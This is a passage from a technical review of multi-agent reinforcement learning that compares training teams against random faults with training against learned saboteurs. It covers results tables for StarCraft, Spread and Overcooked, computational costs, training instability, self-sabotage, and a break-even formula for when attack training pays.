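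EIR had the highest reward in almost all of these tests in StarCraft and the foraging game, apart from an idealised version that knew who the saboteur was. Averaged over the different disturbances, its advantage over the other methods was 25.45% in StarCraft, 5.88% in the foraging game and 5.81% in the matrix game. These averages do not measure how much EIR gained under random faults, because random action was only one of the many tests they cover. Li and colleagues also did not include a team trained with a randomly acting member, so even a clear gain would not show whether that simpler training would have done as well.

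In the tests with corrupted observations, tolerance carried over in only one direction. RMAAC, which trains agents with corrupted observations, withstood such observations but failed when a team member's actions changed. EIR had trained only with a member whose actions a saboteur controlled, yet it also coped with corrupted observations. Li and colleagues explain that a misled agent affects the team only through its actions, and a saboteur could have taken the same actions. This argument applies equally to random faults.

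Kazari and Dán doubt that this works so well in practice. They argue that training against one worst-case attacker can make a team too specialised to recognise or handle other kinds of bad behaviour, including ordinary failures. To study this, they grade attackers by the harm they do to an ordinary reference team. If that team earns $V_{\max}$ when everyone works, $V_{\min}$ with the worst saboteur and $V$ with a particular attacker, the attacker's severity is

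$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}.$$

Preparing a team for the worst saboteur guarantees little about how well it handles mild failures. Suppose the ordinary team earns 20 points when everyone works and 8 with the worst saboteur. An attacker in the mildest quarter lowers its score by at most 3 points, to no less than 17. A team that prepared only for this quarter could also guarantee at least 17, which is within 3 points of the best possible score. A team that prepared only for the worst saboteur may have no guarantee above 8, so it could fall 12 points short of the best possible score against a mild attacker. Kazari and Dán prove the general version for teams that can see the full state.

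The training method BATPAL divides attackers into four classes by severity and trains one team against the most harmful attacker it can find in each. The agents also learn to estimate which teammate is malicious and how severe the attack is. The table compares BATPAL with EIR and ordinary MAPPO. The StarCraft figures are win rates. In Spread, three agents must cover several landmarks, and the figures are rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

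| Game | Attacker | Ordinary MAPPO | EIR | BATPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Mildest class | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Spread | Most severe class | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Spread | EIR's own attacker | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | Mildest class | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | Most severe class | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| StarCraft, 5 units | EIR's own attacker | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
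| StarCraft, 10 units | Mildest class | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | Most severe class | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | EIR's own attacker | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In Spread and the smaller battle, EIR did better than the ordinary team against the attacker it had trained with but worse against the mildest class. In the larger battle, it did better against all three. So attack training sometimes lowers a team's tolerance of milder misbehaviour. BATPAL had an advantage here because only BATPAL had trained against attackers from the four classes, but it also led in most tests with attackers new to every team.

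The mild attackers also learned to do harm, within the limits of their class, so they can't stand in for random faults. A random team member can also do severe harm. In the StarCraft battles of Lin and colleagues, a random unit reduced the team's average reward by 8.90 points and a learned saboteur reduced it by 10.61. The random unit's severity was therefore 0.84, in the most severe quarter. In a task with plenty of spare capacity, its severity might be close to zero.

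Training against several attackers is not enough by itself either. Kazari and Dán also trained a team against four fixed attackers chosen for variety. In the five-unit battle, this team won 14% to 42% of games against three attackers absent from its training, while BATPAL won 50% to 72%.

Another problem arises if the team's defence works by deterrence. In *Learning to Contest*, when an agent contests a free-rider's claim to a unit, each gets $(1-w)/2$ of it, whereas an uncontested free-rider takes it all. A free-rider that learns will claim less often if it is contested repeatedly. A scripted free-rider keeps claiming regardless, and contesting it recovers 0.35 of a unit when $w=0.3$ but only 0.05 when $w=0.9$, so the defence that worked against learned free-riders weakened against the scripted one as $w$ rose. A broken machine can't be deterred either, so a team that has practised only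 against opponents that respond to it may be unprepared for a robot that keeps driving into the same aisle. The lower limit described above does not apply here, because a free-rider only seeks its own gain.

Attack training probably helps with random faults when the attacker is strong, varied and in control of the same members that the faults affect. EIR's results support this, and StarCraft teams trained with IBAL also did better than other teams when one or two random units stopped working. Neither result includes the comparison with a fault-trained team needed to measure how much of the benefit of fault training an attack-trained team gets.

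### From random faults to sabotage

In the matrix game, fault training gives no protection against attacks, for the same reason as in the example of the two aisles. A loyal agent averages 50 out of 100 with a random partner whatever it does, so fault training teaches it the same convention as ordinary training. A saboteur that knows this convention can reduce the score to zero, while an attack-trained agent still scores 50. By the measure above, the share of attack training's benefit that fault training provides is $(0-0)/(50-0) = 0$. Real training might leave some randomness in the agent's choices, which would slightly raise its score against the saboteur.

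A test with random partners could not reveal the weakness either, because every team would average 50. Few tasks are this extreme. If random behaviour does some harm and the team can limit that harm, fault training will teach the team some caution. The question is how much that caution helps against a deliberate attack.

*Learning to Contest* provides a rough measurement for a related case, because the unchanging free-rider in its training always claims, like a machine stuck on one action. The table shows how a newly trained free-rider scored against teams that had trained with either this one or a growing collection of learned ones. A score of 1 means the free-rider got no more than its fair share, and 6 means it took everything. The last column applies the transfer measure. Its ordinary team trained to share fairly and never met a free-rider, and the newly trained free-rider scored 6 against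 it at every level of waste.

| Fraction wasted when agents compete | Trained with the fixed free-rider | Trained with learned free-riders | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 78% |

Training with a fixed fault seems to bring most of the benefit, but these percentages are almost certainly too high because the ordinary team also had a different network and training objective. Teams trained with that objective or similar ones were not robust even when they got the same adversarial training as the paper's own method, so some of the improvement from 6 to about 2 must come from the objective rather than from practice with a free-rider. A fair comparison would need a team with the same network and objective, trained without free-riders.

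The fixed free-rider also claims, which is the main thing a selfish agent would want to do. Similarly, a robot stuck in the only doorway would give its teammates practice with one of a saboteur's best plans, while a robot that stops at its charger would not. Transfer should therefore depend more on how often a failure creates the situations a saboteur would seek out than on whether the failure is random.

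The other evidence on whether training with random faults prepares a team for malicious teammates is indirect and mostly discouraging. Vehicles trained with random sensor faults coped poorly when a learned opponent chose the faults, though those faults affected observations rather than whole team members. MARTA's results under unfamiliar faults are more encouraging, but MARTA trains with faults timed to do harm, and its tests did not include a best-response attacker. Training only with random faults is therefore not enough reason to assume that a team can withstand a saboteur, except in tasks where a saboteur can do little that a random fault would not.

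A small addition to an existing StarCraft experiment would give a first direct measurement of transfer in both directions. Li and colleagues already had an ordinary team, an attack-trained team, a random test and a best-response test, with one bad marine out of four each time. The missing team could be trained using MAPPO with a marine that sometimes acts at random, in five separate runs, and 20 attackers could then be trained against the finished teams.

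## What each kind of training costs

A team trained to tolerate failures may get less reward when all its members work properly. Training may also take longer or go wrong, and somebody has to decide which failures to include. These drawbacks vary a great deal between methods, even between two that train against saboteurs.

### Performance when nobody fails

Phan and colleagues found that ARTS training reduced nominal performance in their eight-agent factory. Loyal agents trained with six saboteurs in every team finished their tasks less often when all their partners were cooperative. One likely reason is that they had learned to avoid everybody. They had also never trained with more than one loyal partner. The test may exaggerate the loss, because half of each tested team came from other training runs, and even ordinary agents often play badly with partners they haven't trained with.

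Li and colleagues found no such loss with EIR, which scored about as well as ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack. Its agents spent half of their training episodes in a fully loyal team and never faced more than one saboteur. They could also form beliefs about who was bad, whereas ARTS agents had to treat all teammates alike.

In the doorway example, a robot that cannot tell healthy colleagues from bad ones should always wait if more than a quarter of them are bad, so it loses 2 points with every healthy colleague. A robot that recognises healthy colleagues avoids this loss. But EIR may not have needed beliefs to preserve its score. Li and colleagues describe its performance without an attack as generally on par with the other methods, including EIR without the belief network. In their games, practising with a healthy team half of the time may have been enough.

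In StarCraft without attacks, WALL's three competitors won 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points fewer games than ordinary teams, while WALL lost nothing.

For fault training, the best figures come from Zhao and colleagues, though they did not test their StarCraft teams entirely without crashes. The lowest crash rate they tested was 1% per unit, at which about 97% of games with three units and 92% of games with eight have no crash. These are the average win rates at that rate, in per cent:

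| Map | No faults in training | Fixed 1% | Fixed 5% | Fixed 10% | Curriculum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 67.0 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 85.3 | 86.9 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 8 Marines against 5 Zealots | 94.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 8 Stalkers against 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots | 88.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 93.9 |

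Training with a fixed fault rate lowered the win rate in five of the twelve cases, by up to 7.2 points. The curriculum and the adaptive coach, whose settings Zhao and colleagues had tuned, did not lower it on any map.

Shi and colleagues did not directly measure how fault training affects performance when nothing fails. In the basic chase without failures, their fault-trained team's completion rate was 3.1 percentage points lower than an ordinary MADDPG team's. Fault training could explain the gap, but the fault-trained team also had a different network and may have played a different version of the task. They also compared several methods in a chase without faults and found similar results, but those teams had all trained without faults.

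### Computation

Each of a team's $N$ members may be loyal or bad, which gives $2^N$ combinations. Leaving out the one in which everybody is loyal, a team faces

$$2^N-1$$

possible sets of bad members. That is 15 sets for a team of four, 255 for a team of eight and 65,535 for a team of sixteen. One of the sets contains the whole team, so nobody is left to defend it.

Random faults produce just as many sets of failed members, but most of them are rare. If each of eight members fails independently with a probability of 10%, then 81% of episodes have at most one failure, and these cover only nine of the 256 sets. The simulator can draw any of the others without learning anything, but a saboteur has to learn what to do in each set and gets little practice if there are many. If the 5,000 training episodes in Phan and colleagues' factory were spread evenly over 255 sets, each would get about 20.

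Training a separate saboteur policy for each member of every possible set of bad teammates would take $N\,2^{N-1}$ policies, or 1,024 for a team of eight. ARTS uses only eight, each of which must work in many different groups.

Fault training needs no additional policies, though some designs add critics. Shi and colleagues gave each agent one critic for the healthy phase and one for each teammate's failure, so a team of eight would need 64 critics.

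Attack training can also take a lot of simulated play. EIR's saboteur updates up to ten times as often as the team, so the team can need ten times as much play for the same number of updates. MARTA slowed learning considerably in one of its six comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues trained all their StarCraft teams for the same 2 million steps, with or without faults. Finding good settings for the adaptive coach takes the most computation in their method. Trying all 16 combinations with five training runs each would take 80 runs per map, compared with five for an ordinary team.

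*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* compares MIR3's training time with those of several methods that prepare for attacks. ROMAX and M3DDPG treat every other agent as an adversary. ERNIE does too, but it trains the value function to change little when the other agents' actions change. ROM-Q considers each set of bad members separately. The table shows seconds per training epoch on the same computer. The StarCraft team had four marines, and the robot team was the ten robots that had to gather in one place.

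| Method | StarCraft with MADDPG | StarCraft with QMIX | Ten robots with MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MIR3 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| ERNIE | 0.40 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | not tested | 2.16 |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 1.01 | 2.43 |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | not tested | 2.82 |

MIR3 takes 3% to 17% longer than ordinary training. The other methods take 42% to 71% longer in StarCraft, and 2.6 to 4.6 times as long with the ten robots. The larger team probably explains much of the greater slowdown with the robots, since M3DDPG, for example, must calculate a harmful change for nine other agents instead of three. The StarCraft times with MADDPG are less certain because they varied by 0.11 to 0.16 seconds, about as much as the gaps between methods.

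These times cover training alone. MIR3 also needs attackers to choose the weight of its penalty, and every method needs them for a proper test. Li and colleagues attacked each member of every trained team separately. With seven methods, five runs of each, and three games with teams of two, four and four members, this took 350 attackers for 105 teams. Attacks by several members at once would multiply that number, so the MIR3 researchers tested only five randomly chosen pairs of saboteurs. The attackers also become outdated whenever the designer retrains the team.

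Testing with random faults only requires running the trained team. Shi and colleagues, for example, ran 2,000 episodes for each fault time. Phan and colleagues note that even in ordinary software, testing typically takes half of the development cost.

### When training breaks down

Attack training is less stable than fault training because the saboteur keeps adapting to the team. In Phan and colleagues' factory experiment, the two methods that train one loyal agent against all the others, Minimax and QMixMax, learned slightly faster than the other methods for the first 1,000 episodes, but their performance fell sharply after about 3,000 of the 5,000 episodes.

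The number of saboteurs cannot be the whole explanation. In a team of four, ARTS with three-quarters saboteurs also leaves a single loyal agent, yet by the end of training nearly all loyal agents in those teams finished their tasks. The cause is probably how the loyal agent learns. Minimax and QMixMax update it as if the saboteurs always took the actions they rate as most harmful, so errors in those ratings may also distort the loyal agent's value estimates. Phan and colleagues did not test this.

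The tests covered only the policies from the end of training. A copy saved at episode 3,000 might have done much better, so some of the poor results for QMixMax's loyal agents may come from training for too long. Saving copies is easy, but choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on the current saboteur, because a falling score in training may mean either that the team has got worse or that the saboteur has got better.

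Li and colleagues had trouble making the saboteur learn faster than the team, as their convergence proof assumes it does. A higher learning rate makes each update change the saboteur's policy more, but in the matrix game its learning was unstable even at a rate of 0.0005 and got worse at higher rates. Rates slightly above the team's worked, but only after a lot of tuning. Updating the saboteur more often solved the problem but required more play.

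Fault training can also fail, as it did without prioritised sampling on Shi and colleagues' patrol task. Results can also vary widely between runs. On the map with eight Stalkers, at a crash rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the win rate was 12.2 points with the adaptive coach and 4.9 with ordinary training. With three Stalkers, it was 6.7 with the coach and 15.3 with ordinary training.

### Self-sabotage

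Attack training has a further problem in cooperative tasks, because an agent rewarded for lowering a partner's score can ruin the task they share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (November 2025) calls this self-sabotage. It is one way a saboteur can become too strong for its partner to learn anything.

The paper's clearest example comes from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Adversarial diversity, a method meant to find different ways of playing, trains agents to score well with their own partners and badly with others. In a small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. They did this by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that unfamiliar partners could not serve any food, rather than by finding incompatible strategies.

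The proposed remedy is to require every attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one possible partner:

$$\min_{\sigma}\ J(\pi,\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sigma\in\operatorname{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some partner } \pi'.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under attack, $\sigma$ is the attacker's policy, and $\operatorname{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the most with partner $\pi'$. In the paper's small matrix game, the rule excludes the action that always gives both players −1, because it is never a best response. If the learner always plays A, the attacker can still choose the action that goes with B. The learner can counter this by playing B more often, and it ends up playing A and B equally often, which earns it at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

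Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) puts this into practice by giving the attacker a training partner, called a manipulator. One round of training goes as follows:

1. A copy of the attacker takes a few learning steps towards earning as much as it can with the manipulator.
2. The program pairs the updated copy with the learner and records the learner's score.
3. The manipulator changes its own policy so that the attacker's next learning steps will lower that score further.
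4. The real attacker takes one learning step with the manipulator, and the learner updates its policy in the usual way.

The attacker therefore learns to cooperate with a partner whose habits clash with the learner's, rather than to do harm directly. On the factory floor, if a manipulator always passes on the right, the attacker learns to do the same and gets in the way of a robot that expects everyone to pass on the left. In Overcooked, one fixed agent expected both cooks to circle the kitchen clockwise. It scored 240 with its usual partner but 4.6 with an RPG attacker that went anticlockwise.

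When RPG replaced the usual objective in adversarial diversity, agents in the small kitchen scored 240 both with their own partners and with others. RPG was also tested as a form of attack training, in a game where two agents collect red or green coins. They earn a reward for matching colours but can't see each other's position. The table shows the trained agents' scores. The regret attack searches for partners with whom another agent does well but the tested agent does badly.

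| Training | RPG attack | RPG regret attack | Unrestricted saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Attack training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack training with RPG | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Regret training | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Regret training with RPG | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |

Ordinary attack training did worse than no attack training, because its attacker collected no coins and the learner never learned what earned a reward. Agents trained with RPG did much better than ordinary agents against the regret attack and slightly worse against the simpler attack.

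The last column shows the main limitation. An unrestricted saboteur collects no coins, and no partner can score without its help. RPG prepares a team for members that behave sensibly but unexpectedly, which is useful when agents from different training runs must work together. It does not prepare a team for an intruder that wants the task to fail. It is also unlikely to prepare one for a robot that freezes permanently, because such a robot would rarely be the best partner for any teammate.

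The rationality rule also allows sabotage when an agent's partner ruins the task whatever anyone does, because all policies then earn the same and so count as best responses. RPG's attackers avoided this in the experiments, perhaps because an agent learns nothing from a partner when its own actions make no difference. RPG also takes more computation, since the manipulator's update has to calculate how its own behaviour would change the attacker's learning. The paper suggests looking for a way to do this with less computation.

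### Deciding what to train for

Fault training needs a realistic fault distribution, which can be hard to get for reliable machines. Suppose each of four factory robots breaks down once in 1,000 shifts. Estimating that rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 breakdowns, or 25,000 shifts, which is 23 years at three shifts a day. Records from other factories with the same robots would help, but they might not show how often two robots in this factory fail together.

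A rough estimate of the failure rate is often enough. In the earlier example, the shortcut gained one point with a healthy team and lost ten after a failure. To decide whether the robots should use it, the designer only needs to know whether fewer than one episode in eleven contains a failure.

Attack training does not need a list of faults, but the designer has to limit the saboteur. Li and colleagues switched off collisions in their foraging game because a saboteur could collide with a teammate and leave both stuck for the rest of the game. The MIR3 researchers gave their StarCraft teams extra units because the tasks became unwinnable when one unit became malicious. In a real factory, nobody can switch off collisions, and an extra robot costs money. If the work needs three robots, adding a fourth to cover for a saboteur makes the team a third larger.

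Before training, the designer can check what happens when the loyal members are told who the saboteur is, as Li and colleagues did in their idealised version of EIR. If the team still earns nothing, better detection won't help, and the designer needs a weaker saboteur, a different floor plan or a spare robot. The designer can weaken the saboteur, for example, by limiting how many members it controls or for how long, or by penalising each fault, as in MARTA. Each limit also excludes some attacks that a real intruder could carry out.

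Tuning adds work to both kinds of training. Designers usually choose settings, such as the learning rate, that give the best score without failures. In a study of more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that teams tuned this way often cope badly with disturbances. Tuning for tolerance means also testing every candidate setting with failures. If the failures include sabotage, designers may have to train new attackers for each setting.

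### When attack training pays

Suppose a designer must choose between a fault-trained and an attack-trained team. Let $p_F$ be the probability that a shift has a random fault and $p_S$ the probability that it has a saboteur, and assume that a shift never has both. Let $d_H$ be the number of points by which the fault-trained team is ahead when everyone works, $d_R$ its lead under random faults, and $g$ the attack-trained team's lead under sabotage. Attack training pays if

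$$p_S\,g > (1-p_F-p_S)\,d_H+p_F\,d_R,$$

which means that the probability of sabotage must exceed

$$p_S^*=\frac{(1-p_F)\,d_H+p_F\,d_R}{g+d_H}.$$

The invented scores used earlier to explain transfer can serve again. The fault-trained team earned 9.5 points with no failure, 8.5 with random faults and 2 with a saboteur, and the attack-trained team earned 8.5, 8 and 6. So $d_H=1$, $d_R=0.5$ and $g=4$. If one shift in five has a random fault, the break-even point is

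$$p_S^*=\frac{0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5}{4+1}=0.18.$$

Attack training would be worthwhile only if more than 18% of shifts had a saboteur. At 18%, both teams would average 7.95 points, and the ordinary team, which earned 10, 6 and 1, would average 7.58. The ordinary team would be the best choice if there were no sabotage and fewer than one shift in six had a random fault.

The break-even point is very sensitive to some of these numbers. All the changes below are invented too, and each row changes only one thing:

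| Change | Sabotage needed for attack training to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 18% of shifts |
| The attack-trained team earns 9.4 points instead of 8.5 when everyone works | 4.4% |
| Sabotage costs the fault-trained team 500 points instead of leaving it with 2 | 0.18% |
| Attack training and testing cost an additional 0.5 points per shift | 28% |
| A stronger saboteur cuts the attack-trained team's score from 6 to 4 | 30% |

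Preserving nominal performance therefore matters a lot when sabotage is rare. If attack training doesn't reduce performance in healthy shifts or under random faults, as may be true of the best methods in some games, any risk of sabotage is a reason to use it, and only the extra computation and design work count against it. A rare attack can also justify the training if it does enough damage.

The last row is uncertain because either team's true score under sabotage may be lower than the measured one. If the error is larger for the attack-trained team, the real break-even point is higher than the calculated one. The formula also uses the same probability of sabotage for both teams. An intruder who can find out how each team trained may prefer to attack the one that is easier to ruin, which would make attack training worth more than the formula indicates.
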